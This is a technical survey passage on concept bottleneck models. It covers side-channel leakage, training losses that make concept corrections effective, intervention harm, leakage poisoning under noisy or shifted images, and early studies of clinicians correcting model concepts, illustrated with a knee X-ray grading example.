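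Espinosa Zarlenga then trained the same models with all 112 concepts. The previously unresponsive models improved as an oracle corrected their concepts, though less than an independently trained strict CBM did. The embedding model without RandInt improved only slightly. Both the size of the side channel and the gaps in the list therefore seem to affect how well a model responds to correction. A hospital that tests a model with a complete list could not assume that the model will stay correctable with a shorter one.

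Adding L_int made all the unresponsive models correctable. Before any corrections, the hybrid with 500 unnamed units named the right species for 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for the strict model. Its accuracy rose as the oracle corrected concepts, and after several corrections it exceeded the strict model's accuracy with all 22 corrected. Its concept scores were about as accurate, with a mean AUC of 93.65 against 93.90.

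The extra accuracy before corrections comes mostly from the side channel, while L_int made the model respond to corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar pattern. Its model responded to corrections even without L_int when it had 20 unnamed units, but with 500, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged unless training included L_int.

Espinosa Zarlenga also found the same trends with all 312 CUB attributes, with automatically generated concepts for CIFAR-10, with nine concepts for the animals, and with photographs of 717 kinds of scene. The scene dataset had only about 20 images per class, few enough for unnamed units to memorise, so training randomly switched off 75% of those units at each step.

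Leaky models might use the named concepts in a way no expert would recognise. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the weights of the linear label predictors by counting, for each species, how many of the five inputs with the largest weights in the strict model were also in the hybrid's top five. The average was 4.31, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared an average of 4.45. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

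This is good evidence that L_int makes the label predictor use the named concepts much as a strict model does, but weaker evidence about how much the unnamed units matter. Five hundred small weights can together affect the prediction more than five large ones, and the hybrid's lead of almost 26 points must come from information that the strict model did not have.

### A curve that training rewards

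In one of the paper's experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network and assigned a bird concept to each of 22 units in its second-to-last layer. Training left out the concept loss, which would have penalised a unit for failing to predict its concept. It used only the task loss and L_int, which penalises the network for predicting the wrong species after the 22 units are overwritten with true concept values.

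Accuracy rose as an oracle corrected these units. The units' own values also tracked the concepts to some extent, with a mean AUC of 80.79, where 50 is chance. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as support for the localisation hypothesis, since L_int had concentrated concept information in the right units without an explicit objective to predict concepts.

The same result supports a more sceptical inference, which the paper does not draw. L_int trains the label predictor to give the right answer when someone enters true values, and an intervention curve measures how well it does this. A rising curve is then mainly a sign that training worked, and only weak evidence that the uncorrected scores measure the concepts they are named after.

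If a unit labelled "red wing" outputs 0.5 for every photograph, the label predictor can still learn what a red wing implies about the species, because the L_int step replaces that output with the true value. Accuracy then goes up when an overseer enters "yes", even though the score she replaced contained no information about the bird.

The tuning strengthens this concern. Espinosa Zarlenga tried several weights for L_int and kept the one with the largest area under the intervention curve on validation images, so the model was selected by a measure close to its training target. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already fine-tuned ordinary networks to respond to concept corrections, and these networks responded better than post-hoc CBMs with or without a residual.

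*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests post-hoc CBMs with random concept directions, because if a meaningless bottleneck can score well, accuracy is an unreliable sign of faithful concepts. The network without a concept loss suggests that correctability may be an unreliable sign too.

The hybrid's concept scores are still meaningful. Training included a concept loss for them, and their AUC of 93.65 is separate evidence that they track the named concepts. But if the sceptical reading is right, a developer who trains with L_int should report the accuracy of the concept scores alongside the curve. An overseer uses the scores to decide what to correct, and many more of them would be wrong in the network without a concept loss.

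### What the overseer cannot see or change

Suppose a hospital adds unnamed units to the ten-concept knee model. A bone cyst can now affect the grade, which may make the grade more accurate. But the radiologist cannot see whether the model detected a cyst. If it mistook a scratch on the film for one, she has no cyst score to correct, and she could set all ten findings to their true values and still get a grade that depends on the scratch.

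Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a strict model can't fully explain its answers either. That is true if an explanation has to account for the correct grade. But an overseer also needs to know what produced the model's grade, and a strict model without leakage is better for this because its label predictor receives only the ten scores. It may be wrong more often, but the radiologist can trace each wrong grade to a finding or to the rule that combines the findings. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, but treats these as a general problem of neural networks, which leaves the safety concern unanswered.

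The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* spreads each correction to the unnamed units as well as to related concepts. This can remove an inconsistency, such as an unnamed unit that still reflects a bone spur after the radiologist has deleted it. But she still can't inspect the unnamed units, and her correction changes them by amounts that differ from one film to the next.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by running it twice, once as usual and once with the side channel set to a value that does not depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. They point out that a model can respond well to corrections while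 a lot of information about the answer passes through the side channel.

They also found that models may use a side channel more than necessary. Penalising disagreement between the two runs made the models rely more on their concepts and respond better to corrections. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. So a designer who accepts some leakage for accuracy can still limit it.

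A hospital could run the same comparison on a single film. Post-hoc CBMs make this easy because anyone can drop the residual predictor and see the grade based on the concepts alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly left confident predictions unchanged and changed the answer when the concepts had led to a wrong one. If the two grades differ, the radiologist learns that something outside the ten findings changed the result, but not what it was. She can then look at the film more closely or overrule the grade.

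## When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

A side channel can carry information that a radiologist cannot see, but it can also compensate for the encoder's mistakes. An accurate correction to a concept may then turn a right answer into a wrong one. Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ at 0.01 was a mild case. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues devoted a study to such cases and named the problem intervention harm.

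### Partial and full corrections

Let S again be the set of corrected concepts, and R(S) the model's expected task loss after those corrections, with any unnamed units left as the encoder computed them. Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(∅) is the expected loss before any correction. The corrections in S are harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* defines intervenability as the same difference with the sign reversed, averaged over the edits that someone might make.

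Correcting some of a model's concepts can make its answer worse even when correcting all of them would not. Suppose a model calculates a grade by adding its scores for bone spurs and narrowing. Both true scores are 1, so the right grade is 2. The encoder returns 2 for spurs and 0 for narrowing, but the errors cancel and the grade is still right. If a radiologist corrects only the spurs score, the grade falls to 1, which is wrong. Correcting the narrowing score as well would return the grade to 2, but she has no reason to know that she should continue.

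### A side channel that hides the encoder's error

Unnamed units can make the answer worse even when an overseer corrects every concept. For example, a model might have one concept and one unnamed unit, which its label predictor adds together. For one image, the concept's true value and the right answer are both 1. The encoder wrongly outputs 0 for the concept, but the unnamed unit outputs 1, so the answer is 0 + 1 = 1. When the overseer corrects the concept to 1, the unnamed unit still outputs 1, and the answer becomes 2.

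Ordinary training can produce this arrangement because the task loss depends only on the sum. If the encoder regularly misses the concept in a certain kind of image, the side channel can learn to supply the missing 1. The label predictor is never trained on cases where someone fixes the encoder's mistake but leaves the side channel's compensation in place.

### How large the harm can be

Verghese and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency (for the unnamed units) and localisation (for the concept scores). The theorem shows that a model can meet localisation exactly, come as close to sufficiency as anyone likes, and still suffer unlimited harm from a true correction. In symbols, for every ε > 0 and every M > 0 there is a case with

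sufficiency gap < ε, localisation gap = 0, η(all concepts) > M,

where each gap is the difference between the two sides of the condition.

The proof builds such a case from a named concept C and an unnamed factor U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is Y = C + bU for some large number b. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The side channel Z stores whether U matches the encoder's guess about C (0 for a match, 1 for a mismatch), rather than U itself. The label predictor compares Z with the concept score to work out U, then adds b times that value to the concept score.

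Suppose b is 10, C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1. The encoder wrongly returns 0 for C, which matches U, so Z is 0. The label predictor receives a concept score of 0 and a match, which imply that U is 0, so it outputs 0 and is off by 1. If an overseer then enters the true value of C, the side channel still indicates a match, which now implies that U is 1. The label predictor outputs 1 + 10 = 11 and is off by 10.

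Whenever the encoder errs, the correction turns an error of 1 into an error of b, so the expected squared error rises from p to b²p. If the encoder errs 1% of the time and b is 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1. The sufficiency gap is only about 0.08 bits, out of the one bit that the side channel should carry. A smaller p shrinks the gap further, and a larger b can keep the expected error after correction just as high. Changing b doesn't affect the gap because mutual information measures how well one can tell the values of U apart, regardless of how large an error results from confusing them.

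A better label predictor would not have helped. Even a predictor given the true C and Z gets U wrong with probability p, so the lowest possible squared error after the correction is 0.99. To reduce this error, the side channel would have to store U itself. L_int, the loss term that penalises wrong answers after a full correction, rewards that change because a model with the true C and U gets every answer right. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against treating the two conditions as a guarantee than against training on L_int.

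Espinosa Zarlenga was mainly concerned that corrections might do nothing even when both conditions hold. The theorem shows that they can also make the answer worse. It proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how often training produces them. Because the proof uses only one named concept, it covers only full correction, though Verghese and colleagues argue that the same mechanism can operate at any single step of a longer series of corrections.

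### A penalty for each step that raises the loss

L_int applies only to the state in which every concept has its true value. A model could do well there and badly after three corrections, which is about where a busy overseer might stop. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic intervention loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

Here ℓ(S) is the task loss on one training example after the corrections in S, and S ∪ {i} adds a correction to concept i. The difference is the change in loss caused by that extra correction. Taking the maximum with zero counts any decrease in loss as zero, so a large improvement on one image cannot offset a worse result on another. The average is over training examples and many choices of S and i.

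Suppose the loss on an image starts at 0.60, rises to 0.70 after one correction and falls to 0.50 after two. L_mono adds a penalty of 0.10 for the first correction and none for the second, while L_int depends only on the final loss of 0.50. A path of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 also gets an L_mono penalty of 0.10, although the loss never exceeds its starting value. Penalizing every increase is therefore stricter than penalizing only harm, but if no single correction ever raises the expected loss, no set of corrections can be harmful.

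Fifty concepts allow more than a quadrillion sets, so training uses only a sample of them. For each batch of images, the procedure picks five steps. It chooses at random how many concepts someone has already corrected, puts the concepts in random order, and takes the next one as i. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the label predictor but not the concept scores. Without this restriction, the model could lower the penalty by making the concept scores less accurate. When Verghese and colleagues removed the restriction, concept error rose significantly on their artificial data.

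### All 120 orders of five corrections

The artificial data let Verghese and colleagues check every possible correction. Each example had five named concepts, which give 32 possible sets of corrections and 120 orders in which to make them. Each also had 2 to 15 concepts that the model was never told about, and the input was a noisy mixture of all the concepts. The answer was yes or no, and the researchers varied how much it depended on the unnamed concepts. They trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs.

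Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding L_int made full correction beneficial on average, but partial correction could still cause harm. Adding L_mono as well reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm from full correction, so the two terms seem to have different effects. At moderate weights, the terms changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

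In these data, when the answer depended more on concepts missing from the list, correcting every listed concept did more harm, and a larger share of correction orders caused harm partway through. The size of the worst harm from correcting only some of the concepts had no clear relation to how much the answer depended on missing ones.

### Fifty bird attributes at a time

In the CUB experiment, Verghese and colleagues used the attributes recorded for each photograph instead of the species-level vote that many other results rely on. They made 80 lists of 50 attributes, chosen to leave different amounts of information about the species unexplained. For each list, they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 unnamed units on image features from CLIP. An oracle then corrected every model's concepts in the same 512 random orders.

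Without either extra loss term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. After training with L_int, the same correction lowered it by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state before all 50 concepts were corrected, and adding L_mono reduced this to 51.4%. Concept lists that left more about the species unexplained led to more harm, both partial and full. Accuracy before correction stayed close to 78% in all three versions. The mean squared error of the concept scores rose slightly, from 0.141 in the basic model to 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both terms.

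The 91.2% includes every order in which even one of the 49 intermediate states raises the average loss by more than a hundred-millionth, so it does not mean that nine in ten corrections do harm. To measure the size of the problem, Verghese and colleagues took the largest rise in average loss at any intermediate state on the sampled paths and averaged it over the 80 lists. The result was 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with L_mono added.

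The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right species. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to that probability falling from 50% to about 49.7%. So the worst state the researchers found was, on average, barely worse than making no corrections, and a change this small would often leave the predicted species unchanged.

These are averages over 2,374 test photographs, and individual photographs can fare much worse. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 80 newly drawn lists and also measured the effect on single images. Some partial corrections raised an image's loss by more than 0.05, and adding L_mono cut the share that did so by 10.6 percentage points. So with L_int alone, at least one partial correction in ten must have raised the loss by more than 0.05, which is over nine times the mean maximum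 for the dataset average. A radiologist reads one film at a time, so how often corrections harm single images matters more to her than the average effect.

She would also start with whatever looks wrong or important, whereas the oracle corrects concepts in random order. Verghese and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation. Harm could be rarer if people pick the errors that matter most, or more common if the errors they notice are the ones the side channel has learned to compensate for.

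### Less harm and less help

Lai and colleagues reproduced the drop in harm but question whether it makes corrections any better. The table gives the average effect of adding L_mono to a model trained on L_int, after they recalibrated the confidence of both models.

| Measure | Change when training adds L_mono |
|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful state | −39.5 percentage points |
| Largest partial harm | −0.0039 |
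| Loss before any correction | +0.0049 |
| Loss after partial correction | +0.0047 |
| Loss after full correction | +0.0054 |

The largest partial harm fell for all 80 lists, but the loss was higher for all 80 at every stage. Harm is measured relative to the model's own starting loss, so it can fall because the model starts with worse predictions. In the table, the starting loss rose by 0.0049, which is more than the harm fell, and the corrected predictions on the worst paths did not detectably improve.

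Harm can also fall because a model responds less to every correction. To detect this, Lai and colleagues split the effect of a correction into two parts:

loss after = loss before + H − G.

H is the average rise in loss, counting images that improve as zero, and G is the average fall, counting images that get worse as zero. Verghese and colleagues' η equals H − G. In one test, Lai and colleagues gave two models the same uncorrected predictions, so that only their responses to corrections could differ. For single corrections, the model trained with the L_mono penalty had 8.5% of the other model's H and 9.3% of its G, so the penalty removed nearly as large a share of the help as of the harm.

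Lai and colleagues also tried a much simpler change, which was to take the models trained on L_int alone and multiply the effect of every correction by a small number, typically 0.13. This reduced the largest partial harm as much as L_mono did, with a lower loss before, during and after correction. If an overseer's corrections had no effect on a model's output, the model would have no intervention harm, but its concept scores would be pseudo-options in Sterz and colleagues' sense.

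The drawback of L_mono is as small as the harm it removes, relative to an uncorrected loss of about 0.74 in one of Lai and colleagues' CUB set-ups. The effect also depends on the penalty's weight, which Verghese and colleagues set to 100 on CUB. Lai and colleagues tried weights of 1 and 3 and got 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm, with no detectable change in the loss after partial correction. A mild penalty may therefore be worth using, but it removes only part of the harm.

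One likely reason for the lost help is that L_mono penalises any rise in loss on any image, even if the correction helps on average. Some of these rises are unavoidable. Learning that a bird has a red wing should make a model favour species in which red wings are common, and this lowers the probability of the right answer for an unusual red-winged bird of another species. In a simulation by Lai and colleagues where the model made the best possible use of its information, each correction lowered the average loss but raised some individual losses. In the CUB models trained with L_mono, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps that lowered the average loss.

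They found a similar trade-off in breast ultrasound, where the concepts are six descriptions that radiologists use, such as a lump's shape and margin, and the answer is benign or malignant. They compared training that minimised the average loss over possible corrections with training that minimised the worst loss. Both methods started from the same uncorrected predictions, and worst-case training reduced H in all 21 comparisons but reduced G by more. When the models were trained and tested on BUS-BRA, a public dataset, H fell by 0.039 and G by 0.073, so the loss after correction was 0.034 higher than with average-loss training.

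These encoders were poor. On BUS-BRA, they predicted each of the six descriptions less accurately than always guessing the most common value would. Where most of the predicted descriptions were right, the two methods did not clearly differ in loss after correction, so a hospital with a better encoder might see little of this effect. Still, a developer who chose between these models by harm alone would have picked the less helpful one on all three ultrasound datasets.

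### Combinations the label predictor has not seen

Verghese and colleagues trace partial harm to unfamiliar combinations of values. During ordinary training, the label predictor receives concept scores and unnamed units that the encoder produced from the same image, and it learns to rely on how they vary together, including on the encoder's usual mistakes. Correcting one value and leaving the rest unchanged can create a combination unlike any in training. L_int helps when every named concept has its true value, but not when some have their true values and others have the encoder's predictions.

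The same problem can arise with a complete concept list and no side channel. Suppose the encoder's scores all fit the wrong species of bird. If an overseer corrects only the wing colour, the list describes a bird with one species' wings and another's beak, belly and tail. If the label predictor was trained on CUB's species-level labels, its training data contained only one list per species, and this mixture may match none of them. Further corrections should eventually produce a list that was in the training data, but the answers until then are hard to predict.

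Lai and colleagues have some evidence that side channels are not the only cause. They trained strict CBMs on ten lists of 50 CUB attributes and looked for the strength at which a single true correction lowers the average loss the most. The usual full strength, 1, was typically too strong for all three training methods. The best strength was typically 0.41 for independent training and 0.16 for sequential training. For joint training it was 0, because a single correction raised the average loss at any strength.

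Leakage could explain the result for joint training, and Almudévar and colleagues attribute similar rises in error in their own experiments to it. It explains the result for independent training less well, because there the label predictor never learns from leaky scores. One true value among 49 uncertain scores is an unfamiliar input for that predictor, which fits Verghese and colleagues' account. But they did not measure how unfamiliar each harmful state was, so their experiments do not test that account directly.

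If the cause is a mismatch between corrected and uncorrected values, a model could also update the uncorrected ones. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* does this for unnamed units. In the example where 0 + 1 became 1 + 1, suppose the model had learned that its side channel falls when the concept rises. It would then lower the side channel after the correction, and the answer could stay close to 1. The paper reports accuracy but not intervention harm, so it doesn't show how often this update keeps a correction from making the answer worse. On both versions of the animal photographs, the concept scores became slightly less accurate over the first few corrections before they recovered. The method also requires the model to have learned how concepts and unnamed units vary together within a single image. If it has learned only that they differ from one image to the next, the correction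 leaves the side channel almost unchanged.

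## Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Most intervention curves so far come from test images that closely resemble the training images. The encoder will probably make more mistakes on images from a new scanner, so a radiologist will have more to correct, and it will matter more that her corrections work.

### Birds on the wrong background

In their 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with a different kind of place for each species. In the training set, for example, all the robins might appear against the sky. The researchers then reshuffled the places for the test set, so the robins might all appear on grass. A model that had learned to recognise robins partly by the sky would then make mistakes.

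The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of these test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that several species share each concept. Red wings appear against several backgrounds in training, so the background predicts wing color less reliably than it predicts species.

Nobody corrected any concepts in this test, so it measures how robust the models are before an overseer steps in. The CBMs still got almost half the birds wrong, and their concept error was about 7%, roughly twice as high as on ordinary CUB. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and warn that the advantage depends on the concepts and the kind of shift. Swapped backgrounds are a favourable case for a CBM because the bird itself looks the same, whereas noise or blur damages the features the encoder needs.

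### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested whether corrections still work after such a shift, and believed they were the first to do so. Their motivating example was a noisy X-ray that an expert can still read. They used CUB with either 112 or 22 concepts, the animal photographs with either 85 or nine, the celebrity task with six of its eight attributes, and CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts labelled by CLIP. They trained the models on clean images and tested them on images with "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets up to 10% of an image's colour values to their maximum or minimum. During testing, an oracle corrected concepts in random order.

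The noise lowered the strict CBM's accuracy on CUB from 71.0% to 14.4%. After the oracle corrected every concept, accuracy was 98.0% on both noisy and clean photographs. A correction in a strict CBM sets a concept to the same value whether or not the image is noisy, so the noise cannot affect the answer once every concept has been corrected.

A side channel can carry the effects of noise to the label predictor even after a correction. In a concept embedding model, correcting "red wing" selects that concept's "present" vector, but the encoder has computed that vector from the noisy photograph, so the label predictor receives numbers unlike those it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The leaked information improves the answer on familiar images but misleads the label predictor on unfamiliar ones, and it remains after the correction. When the researchers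 plotted the embedding model's vectors in two dimensions, noisy and clean photographs formed separate clusters, and these stayed separate after the oracle had corrected every concept.

The table shows accuracy on noisy images as the oracle corrects a growing share of the concepts or concept groups. The last column shows the result for clean images. MixCEM is the researchers' own model.

| Data and model | Noisy, 20% corrected | Noisy, 80% | Noisy, all | Clean, all |
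|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts: strict CBM | 38.3% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Birds, 112 concepts: post-hoc CBM | 15.5% | 74.5% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Birds, 112 concepts: post-hoc CBM with residual | 9.8% | 40.6% | 50.3% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10: strict CBM | 51.3% | 87.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10: concept embedding model | 42.2% | 71.5% | 75.3% | 90.6% |
| Animals, 9 concepts: post-hoc CBM | 26.9% | 61.3% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
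| Animals, 9 concepts: MixCEM | 33.7% | 72.4% | 83.7% | 98.0% |

The two post-hoc CBMs for birds give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in the residual. The residual raised accuracy by about three points on clean photographs without corrections, but lowered it by more than 33 points on noisy photographs with every concept corrected. On CIFAR-10, after a full correction, the embedding model was slightly more accurate than the strict CBM on clean images but 14 points less accurate on noisy ones.

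The early part of the curve is more relevant to an overseer than the strict CBM's 98% accuracy, which CUB's species-level labels inflate. With a fifth of the concept groups corrected, the strict CBM was 80.4% accurate on clean photographs and 38.3% accurate on noisy ones. On noisy photographs, it needed corrections to about 11 of the 28 groups to exceed its uncorrected accuracy on clean ones. Corrections to a strict CBM therefore still work on noisy images, but an overseer has to make many more.

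The noise also didn't affect the oracle, but a person looking at the same noisy photograph would presumably misjudge some concepts and leave others uncorrected.

### Closing the side channel when the encoder is unsure

How accurate should a model be after a correction on an unfamiliar input? Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum, which they call bounded intervenability. For any set S of corrected concepts and any kind of input,

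accuracy after correcting S ≥ accuracy of the best guess from the true values of S alone.

An overseer who enters three findings should get an answer at least as good as those findings would support without the image. To estimate how good that answer would be, the researchers trained a small network on true concept values, hiding some at random. This standard assumes that the concepts relate to the answer in the same way after the shift, as they do when the only change is noise.

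MixCEM tries to meet this minimum without giving up the side channel. It splits each concept's vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a residual r(x) computed from the image. For the "present" vector,

v⁺ = u⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x),

where u⁺ is the fixed part, p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is the uncertainty of that yes/no prediction in bits. If the encoder gives "red wing" a probability of 0.99, 92% of the residual gets through. At 0.9 the share is 53%, and at 0.5 it is zero. The "absent" vector works the same way. This design relies on the researchers' observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy images, and after training they recalibrate the probabilities so that p reflects the encoder's real error rate more closely.

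Training also adds a penalty for wrong answers when the label predictor receives only the fixed parts, selected by the true concept values. It randomly removes residuals too, so the label predictor learns to predict labels without them.

On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate as a concept embedding model on both versions of CUB, and one to two points less accurate on the animal dataset with nine concepts. On noisy images, it was the only model with a side channel that usually stayed near or above the minimum. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of the celebrity curve, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. They also tested blur, lower resolution, and rotation and rescaling. When images were reduced to a quarter of their size and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than concept embedding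 models and IntCEM.

In a harder test, the models learned to predict whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits passed a threshold, with only five of the digits labeled as concepts. The researchers then replaced the handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the embedding model's and 7 points higher than IntCEM's, though the researchers had trouble getting the embedding model to learn this task at all.

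Like the uncertainty rule for choosing corrections, the gate works poorly when the encoder is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, because it then lets most of the residual through. This may happen with swapped backgrounds, since a misleading background needn't make the encoder unsure. With all 112 concepts, strict and hybrid CBMs were more accurate than MixCEM on the new backgrounds before any corrections, although MixCEM stayed above the minimum once the oracle began making corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that if a shift makes a concept unreadable even to an expert, the expert can't correct it, and some poisoned information may remain.

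As with the networks trained on L_int, MixCEM's good curves don't prove that its scores are meaningful. In a smaller bird experiment, the researchers switched off the concept loss, and corrections still greatly raised accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

### Scores that come from the wrong part of the image

An overseer relies on the encoder's scores to decide what to correct. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether each score depends on the part of the image that its concept is about, a property they call locality. Margeloiu and colleagues had already mapped which pixels influence a score. Raman and colleagues changed the pixels and measured the effect.

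Researchers blacked out the area around one body part in CUB's bird photographs and measured how much each concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the relevant part changed a standard CBM's scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. In one photograph, covering the tail left the prediction of tail colour unchanged, evidently because the encoder had predicted the colour from the rest of the bird. The gap was larger on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. There, hiding the relevant area changed the scores by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for an unrelated area. A black patch is an unusual input, but filling the area with an average colour instead gave similar results.

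This need not lower accuracy on familiar images, and Raman and colleagues prove a bound that shows why. Suppose the encoder already knows some other concepts perfectly, and s of their values each predict the tail colour with an error of at most α. If each of these values occurs with probability at least β, some predictor that never uses the tail has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With six such values, if each is present in half the birds and mispredicts the tail 2% of the time, the bound is 3.6%, close to the concept error that Koh and colleagues reported on ordinary CUB. High concept accuracy on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the encoder bases its tail score on the tail itself. On a bird with an unusual tail, or a knee with an unusual combination of findings, the inference fails, and the encoder may still give a confident score.

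Concept encoders can respond to the wrong part of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues made pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so no shape gave any information about another. Seven-layer encoders reached perfect accuracy and relied mostly on the right region. Hiding a shape moved its score by 0.500, while hiding a different shape moved it by 0.052. Yet the researchers could still push a shape's score across almost its full range by altering pixels outside its position to fool the encoder.

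Training on half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter helped, making concept scores vary less between images with the same true value. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on manipulated images did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy. Concept embedding models were harder to manipulate on the shapes, but hiding the wrong shape changed their scores nearly as much as hiding the right one (0.355 against 0.380).

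### Scans from another hospital

In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga lists the danger under distribution shift as a legitimate safety concern and does not try to refute it. His remedy for unresponsive models, L_int, resembles the extra penalty in MixCEM, but it applies to models with no gate on their unnamed units. If training uses only familiar images, L_int does not constrain how those units respond to a film from a new scanner.

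Lai and colleagues tested corrections under a shift that arises in practice, between sources of breast ultrasound images. They compared worst-case with average-loss training and corrected each model on images from all three sources, including those it had not been trained on. On the private hospital's images, worst-case training raised the loss after correction by 0.009 for models trained on that hospital's images, and by 0.137 or 0.115 for models trained on one of the other sources. On the other two sources, the gap was also larger for models trained elsewhere, though in one case only slightly. These figures don't measure leakage poisoning, but a developer who trained and tested both methods only on the hospital's own scans would have seen little reason to prefer either.

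Edits to the model itself can also fail after a shift. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeats a test in which beds appear with cats in training and with dogs afterwards. Setting the misleading concepts to zero made a linear CBM's performance collapse, while a non-linear one still recognised 82.0% of the beds. Editing a model differs from correcting a single image, as an overseer would, but Koh and colleagues had also found corrections less effective with a linear label predictor.

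### Running the curve on shifted data

An assessor can check for leakage poisoning by measuring the intervention curve on both familiar and shifted images, then repeating both runs with a strict CBM trained on the same concepts. The strict model should be trained independently, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that jointly trained CBMs that pass on logits lost accuracy with more corrections when the concept list was short. A baseline with that problem would be too easy to beat.

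If a model is still less accurate on shifted images than on familiar ones after every concept is corrected, its side channel may have lost useful information about concepts missing from the list, or it may be misleading the label predictor. Comparison with the strict CBM helps to distinguish these explanations. MixCEM fell from 98.0% to 83.7% on the noisy animals but stayed above the strict post-hoc model's 73.8%, so its side channel still helped overall. The side channel harmed the post-hoc bird model with a residual, which ended more than 33 points below the version without one.

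The shifted images should come from the conditions in which the model will be used, such as another hospital's scanner, because good results under noise don't guarantee good results under other shifts. People should label the concepts by looking at the shifted images. If the labels come from clean copies, the oracle will enter findings that a radiologist could not have seen in the shifted images.

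## What happens when people make the corrections

Correcting a finding is better for a radiologist than overruling the grade only if the finding is easier to judge than the grade and she notices that the model got the finding wrong. Only experiments with people can show how often both conditions hold.

### Correcting a finding or overruling the grade

Suppose a single wrong finding has caused a wrong grade. The chance that the radiologist repairs the grade by correcting the finding is

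P(repair) = P(she notices) × P(she enters the right value) × P(the model then gives the right grade),

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is about 0.43. If she would grade more than 43% of such films correctly by herself, she does better to ignore the model's findings and grade the films. A radiologist could probably manage that, but a layperson choosing among 200 bird species could not.

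Pugnana and colleagues' model can defer to a person on either a concept or the final answer. They say that concepts are supposed to be easier for people to supply, but their model applies the same penalty for deferring on either. In their bird experiment, the simulated people sometimes misjudged concepts but never the species. Letting the model defer on concepts as well as the species then brought no clear gain over deferring on the species alone. Most laypeople are better at judging the concepts than at identifying the species. The simulated people may be more like a specialist who recognises a disease at a glance but hesitates over the individual signs.

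Many papers use the phrase "human intervention" for experiments without any people. Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024) say in *Are They the Same Picture?* that their image-search system achieves "human-AI complementarity", but a program took the corrections from the dataset's labels. Cagliyan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both report accuracy gains from "human intervention", but programs made those edits too.

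### Clinicians and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes its two experiments as the first to study how people work with a CBM on a shared task. In one, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of these photographs correctly. The clinicians could move a slider for each concept between 0 and 1 and watch the model's answer update. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced a prediction.

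Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 edits across 32 of the 120 judgements. Furby and colleagues counted 48 of these edits as error corrections, meaning that the clinician changed the concept only once and moved its slider to within 0.1 of either end of the scale. The other 45 looked more like exploration, such as moving a slider partway or putting it back. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's answer.

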